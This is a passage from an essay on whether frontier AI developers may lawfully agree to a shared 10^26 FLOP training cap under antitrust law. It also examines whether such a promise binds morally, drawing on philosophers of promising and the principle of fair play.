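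They could also try to distinguish the engineers' case. Felstead notes that the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who take no part in any transaction, so a court might be more lenient. A client who worries about careless engineering can pay more for a careful engineer, but nobody can buy protection from someone else's AI in this way. The distinction is imperfect, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

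The legal case against a bare agreement to stop at 10^26 FLOP seems stronger than the defence. The defence would have a better chance if the cap were a temporary part of a real joint project, such as developing tests that all the companies needed before they could safely continue. Holland & Knight observe that a court would see a plan to fund safety research together very differently from a plan to slow down together, provided that each company set its own timetable. A shared cap would not meet that condition, because the companies would no longer be setting their timetables independently.

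### Four ways to adopt the same number

The legal risk depends heavily on how developers arrive at a cap of 10^26 FLOP. If they sign a joint cap, the terms that make it effective (duties to notify each other, inspections and penalties) also help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead compares versions of *Coordinated Pausing* and finds the one with a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, because each developer contracts only with the auditor. Under that version, however, one developer's failed test would still stop its competitors' work.

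A joint cap could expose companies to expensive lawsuits even if it was probably lawful. Customers who win a case under the Sherman Act receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the cap. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against signing, even if they think a court would probably uphold the cap.

Section 1 requires an agreement, so pledges that companies make independently avoid the problem. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that when companies in a concentrated market watch and match each other's prices, this is "not in itself unlawful". The same reasoning should apply to training limits. If one developer announced on Monday that it would stay below 10^26 FLOP, and two others read this and made the same announcement on Friday, that alone would not prove an agreement.

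A court can infer an agreement without a signed document or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. Every letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each had joined the plan knowing that it depended on the others.

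A public pledge that depends on what competitors do comes close to such a letter. Felstead quotes a 2026 essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If the others replied that they accepted, a court might well treat the exchange as an agreement. An invitation can lead to enforcement action even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used an investor call to tell its main rival how their price war could end.

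The wording of Pachocki's proposal therefore matters. Kaplan describes it as a plan that labs could adopt "individually", each committing itself to the common limits. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Pachocki calls for an industry standard that specifies the first limit. Kaplan's version is legally safer if each developer can choose a different number or drop its limit without asking the others, but this freedom also makes the pledge less reassuring to competitors.

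An independent technical body could set the limit instead, as another of the Chamber's contributors suggests. Courts generally judge technical standards by the rule of reason, because standards can help buyers and make products safer. They are less tolerant if competitors take control of the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against them. An AI standards body would need rules that stop the largest developers from controlling the vote. The developers would also have to remain free to ignore its limit, because a promise to each other to follow it would turn the standard back into a joint cap.

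A government order is the safest form of cap. Felstead argues that the competition problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced such a bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt the development of certain advanced models, but it remained in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Developers may jointly lobby Congress to impose a cap, even though they might not be allowed to agree on one themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to persuade a legislature.

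Official encouragement gives much less protection than an order. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high. They argued that federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Nor would such approval give immunity to a cap that developers agreed at a meeting about the White House Accord. According to CNA, the talks of 3 December dealt with internal controls and auditors. These raise far fewer legal difficulties because each company chooses its own.

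Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow its rules a defence against competition claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricted competition less would not serve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure during the covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would qualify.

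### Exemptions, waivers and guidance

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government pay actual rather than triple damages if they lose a suit. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that well-drafted safety projects could qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a cap on capabilities would. The act could therefore protect developers that build shared tests for dangerous models, but not their agreement to stop training when a model fails one.

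Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, if they are temporary, public and open to review. He also suggests an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, though only the amendment would help much with a cap.

Amodei has asked for government help without settling on one form. Holland & Knight quote a footnote to his September essay that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He also wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A waiver for conversations might not cover a cap that resulted from them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies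 later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Altman, by contrast, saw no need for OpenAI to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety, the Los Angeles Times reports. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, Altman's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines. Amodei and Altman disagree less than it seems, since much safety work involves no limit on anyone's models. Altman's September remark does not settle whether the common limits he supported in November would need an exemption.

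Most officials who have commented oppose an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who thinks that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption are "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law already permits it. The article accepts this for sharing information about threats, but sees greater legal risk in a coordinated slowdown.

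In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was considering clarifying the rules by updating a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share information about cyberattacks. He offered to meet any frontier lab with concerns, but none had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department and the FTC had also asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, to replace those they withdrew in 2024. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts mostly rejected an exemption but still hoped for guidance.

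The department published a memo on AI on 3 December. It covers companies' own use of AI and their duties under existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*), so it is not the guidance on cooperation that the experts wanted. A company with a specific plan can ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not bind courts, customers or state governments. Agencies cannot waive the Sherman Act for everyone, so a full exemption has to come from Congress.

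The main bill on the subject is much narrower than a cap would require. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still seeking changes to that bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if Congress passes the exemption, letting companies warn competitors about a dangerous model would not let them agree on how large the next one may be. The Democrats will control both chambers from January, and many voters said that AI affected their choice, but it isn't clear what the new Congress will do.

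### The European rule

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

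An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition. In 2000 the Commission allowed manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines, and counted the environmental benefit to society in the agreement's favour. This is an encouraging precedent for a cap, because competitors had agreed to give up products that missed a numerical threshold, partly to benefit people who were not their customers. But the Commission could estimate the energy savings, and buyers got some of their money back through lower bills. It would be much harder to estimate how many disasters a limit of 10^26 FLOP would prevent.

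### What remains of an unlawful cap

If a cap breaks competition law, courts will generally not enforce it. In Europe, Article 101 makes a prohibited agreement void. In the leading US case, *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because he and the seller had also agreed to keep onions off the market to support the price. The Supreme Court made him pay because the sale was a complete transaction at a fair price, but it would not have enforced the illegal agreement to withhold onions.

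Suppose the developer in the opening example signed an unlawful cap and then trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The other developers could not get damages for the overrun or an order to stop the training, though an auditor that had inspected the developer's data centres could probably still collect its fee. The developer would have no contractual duty to keep to the cap, and continuing to follow the agreement would be legally riskier than leaving it. It could still decide independently to stay below 10^26 FLOP, and a limit that it had independently written into its SB 53 framework would still apply. The contract's illegality does not settle whether the developer would morally wrong its competitors by breaking its promise to them.

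## Does a promise bind when the number is arbitrary?

Suppose the developer in the opening example promised its competitors not to train above 10^26 FLOP, and no court will enforce the promise. A sceptic could defend training at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP as follows:

1. The cap exists to prevent dangerous AI.
2. Going over it by one per cent adds no noticeable danger.
3. A developer has a reason to keep to the cap only when doing so serves the cap's purpose.
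4. Therefore, the developer has no reason to stop at 10^26 FLOP.

The claim that the overrun adds no danger is probably true, but even a small chance of crossing an unknown danger threshold matters if the result could be a catastrophe. The claim also weakens the developer's case, because if one per cent more compute hardly changes what the model can do, it adds little to the model's usefulness and the developer loses very little by stopping.

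Still, a small benefit would justify the overrun if nothing weighed against it. The argument therefore depends on step 3, and that step would make promises almost useless. Someone who promised to repay a loan on Friday could pay on Saturday whenever the lender did not need the money before then. Competitors ask for a promise because they do not want to rely on the developer's judgement of when stopping serves a purpose.

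### Why promises bind

Philosophers disagree about where the duty to keep a promise comes from, and their answers affect how serious the overrun is.

David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises* (1740), treats promising as a useful human invention. He imagines two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their crops. Saying "I promise" solves the problem, because anyone who says it and then breaks their word faces "the penalty of never being trusted again". AI developers are in a similar position if each would slow down provided the others did. On this account, a developer's first reason to stop at 10^26 FLOP is its own interest in being able to make further agreements.

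A developer has less interest in keeping its promise if nobody would detect that it exceeded the cap. But Hume adds that people who see how useful promises are come to disapprove of breaking them, and that disapproval doesn't depend on whether the breach is detected. He also denies that a secret reservation releases anyone from a promise, so a developer that privately meant "about 10^26 FLOP" when it signed must still keep to the number it gave.

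One objection to Hume is that promises seem to bind even people who share no custom of promising. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines two strangers making a promise across a river, and Liberman (2020) discusses this among the cases that theories of promising struggle to explain. This objection is not a serious problem for a cap, since American and Chinese companies make and rely on promises every day.

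Scanlon thinks that a broken promise mainly wrongs the person who received it, by betraying an assurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out his six-condition "Principle F". Roughly, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it, and both understand what A is doing, then A must do it unless B consents otherwise or A has some special justification. The developer's competitors wanted to be assured that it would stop at 10^26 FLOP, and an assurance that it would stop wherever it felt safe would have been worth little to them.

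This holds even for a competitor that lost nothing. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) retell Scanlon's example of a man who asks someone to promise not to repeat an embarrassing story about him. He would have acted no differently without the promise, but the assurance still mattered to him. Similarly, a developer that promised to stay under 10^26 FLOP and then exceeded it would wrong even a competitor with too few chips to reach that number, whose plans the promise did not change.

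Scanlon's account is less clear about a company that nobody believes. Someone who has broken many promises may no longer be able to assure anyone of anything, yet it would be odd if this freed them from their next promise. If every competitor had expected small overruns from the start, the developer could argue that it never assured them it would stay strictly within 10^26 FLOP.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explains the duty without relying on expectations. He thinks people have a power to create obligations for themselves by promising. *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?* (Molina, 2019) gives the example of a promise to water someone's plants. The promise gives the promisor a reason to water them. It also creates what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain opposing considerations, such as that the promisor's own plants need more care. If Raz is right,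 the developer may not exceed the cap merely for extra revenue. Even if the sceptic is right about the danger, the developer probably also may not act on its own confidence that the overrun is harmless, because the competitors wanted a number so that they would not have to trust each other's views on safety.

Molina doubts that Raz has shown why there is a reason to keep a promise whatever it says. It may be valuable that people can create obligations, but it does not follow that keeping every promise is valuable. Raz (2012), in *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?*, concedes that these reasons are difficult to explain. He later argued that a promise gives its recipient "normative assurance", which includes a right to performance and the power to waive it. Molina finds this unclear, since it cannot mean confidence that the promisor will perform. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power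 to Promise*, argues against any natural power to promise, while Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, tries to supply the argument that Raz lacked. Their disagreement matters most for promises that are of no use to anyone, whereas competitors clearly have a use for a promise to stop at 10^26 FLOP.

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, distinguishes personal decisions from joint ones. A woman who decides to have lunch at a certain café can change her mind alone. But if Anna and Marco have agreed to wait together for a friend and Marco starts to leave, Anna has the standing to demand that he stay, because neither of them can cancel the joint decision alone. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, argues that ordinary agreements are joint decisions of this kind rather than exchanges of promises. On this view, if the developer trained at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP,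 it would be changing a joint decision that it had no right to change alone.

Gilbert does not regard this duty as specifically moral, and she accepts that what people have agreed to do may differ from what they ought to do overall. Someone could therefore agree that the developer owes it to its competitors to stop and still ask whether it should stop. But a slightly better model is a weak reason to override that obligation.

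If the extra one per cent is as harmless as the developer believes, the developer can ask its competitors for permission. Scanlon, Raz and Gilbert all allow for release by consent. A refusal might be unreasonable, but it would show that the competitors cared about the exact number.

### Could the overrun still honour the promise?

Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises* gives the sceptic more support. It argues that anyone who makes a promise communicates, openly or by implication, a reason to do the promised thing for the other person's sake. This reason is the promise's point, and it shapes what the promisor must do. Suppose Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can find her at a crowded rally. If she later prefers her yellow coat, which is just as easy to spot, she can generally wear that instead, as long as she tells him in time. The developer could likewise say that training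 with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP serves the point of its promise as well as staying under the cap would.

But a substitute is acceptable only if it clearly serves the point of the promise at least as well as what was promised. Joel has no reason to prefer red, whereas the competitors can reasonably want the developer to use no more compute than they do. They accepted the cap partly so that none of them would fall behind by keeping to it. Even a one per cent overrun gives the developer a small advantage, and a secret overrun also fails the requirement to tell the competitors in time.

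Even if the competitors cared only about safety, Riedener and Schwind would not let the developer rely on its own opinion if others could reasonably disagree. In their example, Rose promises to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul, and then loses her faith. If Sam could know all her arguments and still reasonably believe in baptism, Rose must still help. AI researchers disagree at least as much about where danger begins. A competitor that had seen all the developer's safety tests might still reasonably want it to stop at 10^26 FLOP.

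The point of a promise can also require more than its literal words. Someone who promises to meet a friend at the pub at eight doesn't keep the promise by arriving at eight and leaving a minute later. Similarly, a developer would break its promise if it reported 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP after moving the rest of its training to a stage that the agreement omitted by mistake, even though the reported figure was within the cap.

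### Numbers that matter because someone chose them

The developer is right that 10^26 has no special merit as a number, but this doesn't matter if the reason to stop there is content-independent, a kind of reason that the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described. *On Content-Independent Reasons* (Sciaraffa 2008) explains that a commander may order many actions that have nothing in common and intend each order to be a reason to obey, whatever the action is. *Content-Independence of Political Obligation* reports that the legal philosopher John Gardner preferred the term "merit-independent", because such a reason comes from the source of the requirement and not from the merits of the action. Promises seem to give reasons of this kind. If the parties had agreed on 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have had the same kind of reason to stop there.

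This does not mean that a promise to do just anything would be binding. Riedener and Schwind imagine Yuri promising Zora to count the blades of grass in his garden, although both know there is no reason to do it. Some philosophers think he would have to start counting, but Riedener and Schwind think he has not made a real promise. In another example, a violinist's practice disturbs her neighbour equally on Mondays and Tuesdays, but he wants her to choose one day so that he can plan around it. She can bind herself to Mondays by promising. A cap resembles the violinist's promise because the parties need some limit and several numbers would do.

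Thomas Aquinas drew a similar distinction in the 13th century. In *Whether every human law is derived from the natural law?*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he writes that some laws are conclusions drawn from moral principles. The rule against killing, for instance, follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Other laws give a general principle a specific form, as a builder must give a house a specific shape. Morality requires that wrongdoers be punished, but people must choose the punishment. Aquinas calls such a choice a determination and holds that it has only the force of human law.

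The legal philosopher John Finnis points out in *Philosophy of Law* (2011) that a community often has to choose between incompatible arrangements that are all acceptable. The choice brings its benefits only if nearly everyone follows it, including those who still think another option was better. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. Sweden switched from left to right on 3 September 1967. Neither side is better in itself, but that would have been a poor defence for a driver who switched a day early.

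If it is wrong to build AI that nobody can control, then "stop before that point" is a conclusion in Aquinas's sense, and "stop at 10^26 FLOP" is a determination. A run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP might have been acceptable before the agreement, but the agreement makes it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, legal rules can create new moral obligations, though a seriously unjust rule would not. Aquinas and Finnis were writing about laws made by a recognised authority. Competing companies have no such authority, so their agreement has to take its place.

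The comparison with driving has another weakness. A driver wants to be on the same side as everyone else, whereas a developer may gain most by exceeding the cap while everyone else keeps to it. In this respect a cap is more like a speed limit, because the parties know where to stop but are still tempted to go further.

A cap can be arbitrary because other numbers within a reasonable range would serve as well, or because it has no connection with its aim. Experts who want to limit dangerous capabilities might defend 8 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as readily as 10^26. But a cap of 10^35 FLOP would be useless because no company could reach it, and a cap on parameters alone would do little if developers could train smaller models on more data. A promise to respect such a cap might still bind if a competitor wanted the cap for some other reason, but the parties could not defend it as a safety measure.

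Within the reasonable range, some numbers are easier to agree on than others. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such conspicuous answers focal points. They also matter in bargaining. A car salesman who names $2,507.63 as his lowest price practically invites the customer to ask for the round $2,500.

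A limit of 10^26 FLOP is focal because it is a power of ten and already appears in California's law. If the parties moved it to 1.01 × 10^26, they would find it harder to explain why they had not chosen 1.02 × 10^26. They therefore have some reason to keep the round number, even if a slightly higher one would be equally safe. But the European trigger threshold of 10^25 FLOP is just as round, so roundness doesn't show which number is the better cap.

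### If one per cent, why not two?

The sceptic's argument does not use any fact about 10^26. It relies on a general rule:

if a run of C FLOP is acceptable, then so is a run of 1.01 × C FLOP.

By that rule, once 1.01 × 10^26 is acceptable, so is 1.0201 × 10^26, and so on. After 232 steps, the run exceeds 10^27 FLOP. Even if the developer wants to take only one step, it is asking everyone to accept a new limit of 1.01 × 10^26, which is as arbitrary as the old one and which nobody else has agreed to. The same argument would allow the next developer to go one per cent beyond that.

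This does not prove that the first step is dangerous. Philosophers have long known that similar reasoning seems to turn a heap of sand into no heap, one grain at a time. The developer may be right about each step separately but still wrong to use a rule that permits all of them.

Derek Parfit gave a moral version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current reaching each of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible. If several developers each exceeded a cap slightly, they could increase danger in the same way, for example by using each other's results to train the next model.

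Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, published in 1990, is even closer to the developer's situation. A person wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. Because he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, each increase seems worthwhile, yet at the top he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to end it. Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next increase will still look worthwhile when he gets there. Many settings would be reasonable, so the choice is partly arbitrary, but it still protects him as long as he doesn't reconsider it every week.

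A developer has stronger reasons than the self-torturer to keep to its stopping point. It can't safely try a higher setting beforehand, and other people would suffer much of the harm if it went too far.

One overrun does not release a developer from a cap. Riedener and Schwind discuss a father who promises his children to give up smoking for the sake of his health, and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, but he must also not smoke again, because his health still matters. Likewise, a developer that had already trained at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP could not use that overrun to justify going on to 2 × 10^26.

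### When a developer may exceed the cap

If the parties' only stated reason for the cap was a mistaken belief that AI became uncontrollable at 10^26 FLOP, the promise loses its purpose once they discover the mistake. But they would usually also have wanted to slow a race between them, and that reason would still apply.

Deception is a better ground for release. If a company persuades its competitors to cap compute while hiding tests that show much smaller models are already dangerous, the competitors may withdraw, because they did not knowingly accept what they were promising. The company cannot use its own deception to escape the cap, since on Hume's view people who intend to deceive are still bound by their words. It is less clear whether a company may keep quiet about efficient training methods. Companies know that their competitors have trade secrets, so ordinary silence is probably acceptable,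 but a false answer to a direct question would not be.

Signing under pressure raises a similar problem. Hume accepts that force cancels a promise, but he thinks a badly wounded man must still pay the surgeon he promised to pay. A developer that signs because it fears what uncontrolled AI might do resembles the surgeon's patient. If it signs because a government has threatened it, Hume might release it from the promise, but Gilbert argues that even coerced agreements create obligations.

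A cap can also stop serving its purpose. In another example from Riedener and Schwind, Leo promises his model ship to Karen because she collects them. She then loses interest, sells her collection, and wants the ship only as firewood, so Leo no longer has to give it to her. If researchers found a reliable way to make models of any size safe, a promise to stop at 10^26 FLOP might lapse in the same way, but only once the evidence was good enough to convince a reasonable competitor.

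More likely, better training methods will make the cap too loose. This gives a developer no excuse to exceed it. If training with 10^26 FLOP now produces a more dangerous model than the parties expected, the purpose of the cap is a reason to stop earlier. The parties should then lower the number. Until they do, a developer might have a moral duty to stay well below it, because the agreement never implied that all training below the cap was safe.

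A developer could be justified in breaking the promise in an emergency, for example if attackers were shutting down hospitals and only a model above the cap could find the flaws they were using in time to stop them. Raz's exclusionary reasons rule out only some opposing considerations, and Scanlon allows for special justifications for breaking a promise. Riedener and Schwind make the same point with the example of a woman who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and is then invited to tea with the Queen. The developer should still tell its competitors before it exceeds the cap, use the model only for the emergency, and return to the cap afterwards. Ordinary pressure to release a product would not justify exceeding the cap, because the promise was meant to exclude that reason. An emergency would also rarely justify an overrun of only one per cent, since so little extra compute would hardly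 improve a model's ability to help. If a competitor's cheating caused the emergency, it may also be unclear whether the agreement still stands.

Shareholders don't have a claim to every possible profit, though managers may feel that they owe it to shareholders to exceed a costly cap. Their duty to shareholders came before the cap, and earlier promises usually take priority over later ones. In Riedener and Schwind's example, a woman who promises her bicycle to one friend and then to another ought normally to give it to the first. But shareholders invest knowing that the company will make commitments, and managers must repay a bank loan even if keeping the money would raise the share price. Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that managers should make as much money as possible for shareholders, added that they must respect the basic rules of society, including its ethical customs, and keeping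 promises is surely one of those customs.

The cost to shareholders is therefore mainly a reason to think carefully before signing. It could also matter afterwards if the managers had no authority to agree to the cap, or if keeping to it would bankrupt the company. A one per cent overrun is very unlikely to decide whether the company goes bankrupt.

### Promises that courts will not enforce

A promise can bind morally even if a court would not enforce it. People generally think they should keep a promise to help a friend move house, even though the friend gave nothing in return and could not sue. The paper manufacturers in *Rose and Frank v. Crompton* ruled out legal enforcement in the same clause in which they "honourably" pledged themselves to the arrangement. Developers could likewise promise to keep to a cap while declining to make it a contract.

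What developers owe each other is less clear if the cap breaks competition law. A promise to do wrong creates no moral duty to do it. In Riedener and Schwind's most extreme example, Uma promises to kill a rival candidate so that Theo will get a job. She must not kill anyone, but since helping Theo is a legitimate aim, she might still owe him some acceptable help, such as proofreading his application. Developers who agree to an unlawful cap for the sake of safety also have a legitimate aim, unlike cement makers who agree to raise prices, so they may owe each other some lawful alternative, such as supporting legislation that would impose the cap. But a moral duty to keep coordinating would conflict with the duty to obey the law, which would normally take priority.

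### Pledges to nobody in particular

Many commitments in AI, such as Anthropic's commitment to delay pretraining its next model, are public announcements that no one has formally accepted. An ordinary promise has a recipient who can refuse it, insist that it be kept or release the promisor from it. It is unclear who could do any of this with Anthropic's commitment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of such cases. Some philosophers think oaths bind even though they are not owed to anybody, and others treat them as resolutions that allow no exceptions. Thomas Hobbes thought nobody can be bound to himself alone, because whoever can bind himself can also release himself. If Hobbes is right, a company that pledges to itself to stop at 10^26 FLOP can change its mind whenever it likes.

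A developer might still owe something to people who rely on its pledge. Gilbert gives the example of a woman who regularly brings food to a homeless man without ever promising to continue. He comes to depend on it, which may give her a moral reason to go on. If a developer announced a cap knowing that competitors would hold back because of it, the developer should at least warn them before exceeding the cap. The duty is stronger if the developer addresses competitors directly and invites them to rely on the pledge, since it has then met most of Scanlon's conditions for a promise.

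Who receives the promise also matters, because the recipient can usually waive it. If developers promise a cap only to each other, they can all agree to drop it, even if the public it protects would object. Promising the cap to the public as well would prevent this, but someone would then need the authority to accept changes on the public's behalf. A legislature could do so for its own citizens, though the dangers of a very capable model would extend to people in other countries.

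## Does fairness require keeping to a shared cap?

A promise creates duties only for those who make it. If four developers promise each other to stop at 10^26 FLOP, a fifth that never signed breaks no promise by training with ten times as much, even if it gains from the others' restraint. Many people would still call this unfair. The principle of fair play is meant to explain why, and it may also give the four signatories a second reason to keep to the cap.

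### The principle and its conditions

H. L. A. Hart stated the principle in a 1955 essay, *Are There Any Natural Rights?*. When people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, he argued, they have a right to "a similar submission" from those who have benefited. The beneficiaries owe this to the people who held back. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, compares Hart's statement with the fuller one that John Rawls gave in 1964. According to Rawls, someone has a duty to do their part in a scheme if:

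1. the scheme is just and benefits everyone in it;
2. it produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates;
3. cooperating takes some sacrifice, or at least restricts each person's liberty;
4. someone who didn't cooperate could still enjoy the benefits, as long as the others did their part;
5. the person has accepted those benefits.

A cap on AI training could meet most of these conditions. The benefit is a slower and presumably safer race, and each developer contributes by giving up models it could have sold. A developer that exceeded the cap while the others kept to it would be free-riding, because it would get both the slower race and a better model.

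A cap might still do some good with one large company outside it, so it is less clear that nearly everyone would have to cooperate. Simmons thinks this condition is unnecessary. He imagines a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. The ban is inefficient, but a resident who ignores it still takes advantage of the neighbours who respect it.

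The developer that wants to train at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP is like this resident. Its overrun may harm nobody, but each of its competitors could have claimed the same exception and didn't. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, makes a similar point about military service. If a country needs only half of its eligible adults to serve, a lottery or some other fair method should decide who stays at home, and nobody may simply excuse herself. If one developer can slightly exceed a cap without doing harm, the parties should likewise decide together which one it will be.

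A signatory usually has this duty of fairness in addition to its duty to keep its promise. The duty of fairness matters most if the promise turns out to be void, because a company whose competitors have held back for two years has already benefited from their restraint.

Because Rawls requires a sacrifice, an agreement under which the parties give up nothing creates no duty of fairness. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary on the White House Accord, argues that the six signatories already had the safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the accord describes. If so, they gave up nothing by signing and cannot complain that other companies failed to make a matching sacrifice. A cap of 10^26 FLOP might likewise require no sacrifice from Anthropic, which says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less. A competitor that stays below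 the cap only because it lacks chips has not made a sacrifice either.

### A developer that declines to sign

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the principle of fairness would let people impose duties on others by doing them favours. In his example, some neighbours find a public address system and assign each of the 365 adults in the area a day on which to play records and tell stories. One resident has enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days when his own turn comes. Nozick thinks the resident need not take it, since he may prefer having no broadcasts to giving up a day. A developer that refused to sign a cap could likewise argue that it never asked its competitors to slow down, so it has no duty to slow down in return.

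Simmons replies that the principle covers only people who have accepted a benefit, not those who have merely received one. To accept it, they must have tried to get it and succeeded, or taken it willingly and knowingly. His clearest case is Jones, who votes against digging a public well and refuses to pay for it, but then fetches water from it every night. Jones never consented to the scheme and the others will never miss the water, yet he owes them his share of the work. Willie enjoys the tidy neighbourhood that his neighbours maintain, but would rather live in an untidy one than spend his weekends gardening. Simmons thinks Willie is not a free rider, because he does not consider the benefit worth the work.

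Whether a non-signatory is more like Jones or Willie depends on which benefit is meant. The safety a cap brings is what Simmons calls an "open" benefit, which people can avoid only with considerable inconvenience. A developer cannot choose to live in a world where AI advances faster. If it sincerely thinks that the slowdown's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, it is in Willie's position.

The slower race also brings a commercial benefit, which a non-signatory has to go and get. While its competitors hold back, it can train a larger model and take their customers. If it speeds up because they have slowed down, it is like the person who fetches water at night. It could reply that the extra customers are only a side effect of a scheme about safety, and Simmons agrees that people who benefit incidentally owe nothing. His example is the friends of someone who grows richer through a scheme and buys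 them presents. But the presents don't damage the scheme, whereas a company that exploits its competitors' restraint to overtake them makes it harder for them to continue. A non-signatory that carries on at its old pace is a harder case, because it also gains customers but has done nothing to take advantage of the cap.

Klosko thinks that some benefits create duties even for people who haven't accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* lists his conditions: the benefit must be worth the effort asked of recipients, people must be able to presume that everyone wants it, and the scheme must distribute benefits and burdens fairly. National defence qualifies, unlike neighbourhood broadcasts, because people need it for a decent life. Protection from an AI catastrophe would surely qualify too, if the cap provides it. But serious people doubt that any achievable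 cap would make them much safer, whereas hardly anyone doubts that a country needs some defence. Klosko allows people to rebut the presumption, and a non-signatory would have more grounds for doing so than someone evading conscription.

A non-signatory might also offer to contribute in another way, for instance by publishing all its safety research. Klosko accepts such substitutes in small schemes. In his view, a runner whose neighbours clean the path he uses may bake cakes for them instead of helping, but a conscript may not make documentaries about the army instead of serving. People tend to overrate their own contributions, and if everyone could choose a substitute, the country might end up undefended. The same reasoning applies to developers, since none would keep to the cap if each decided that its research was worth more than its restraint.

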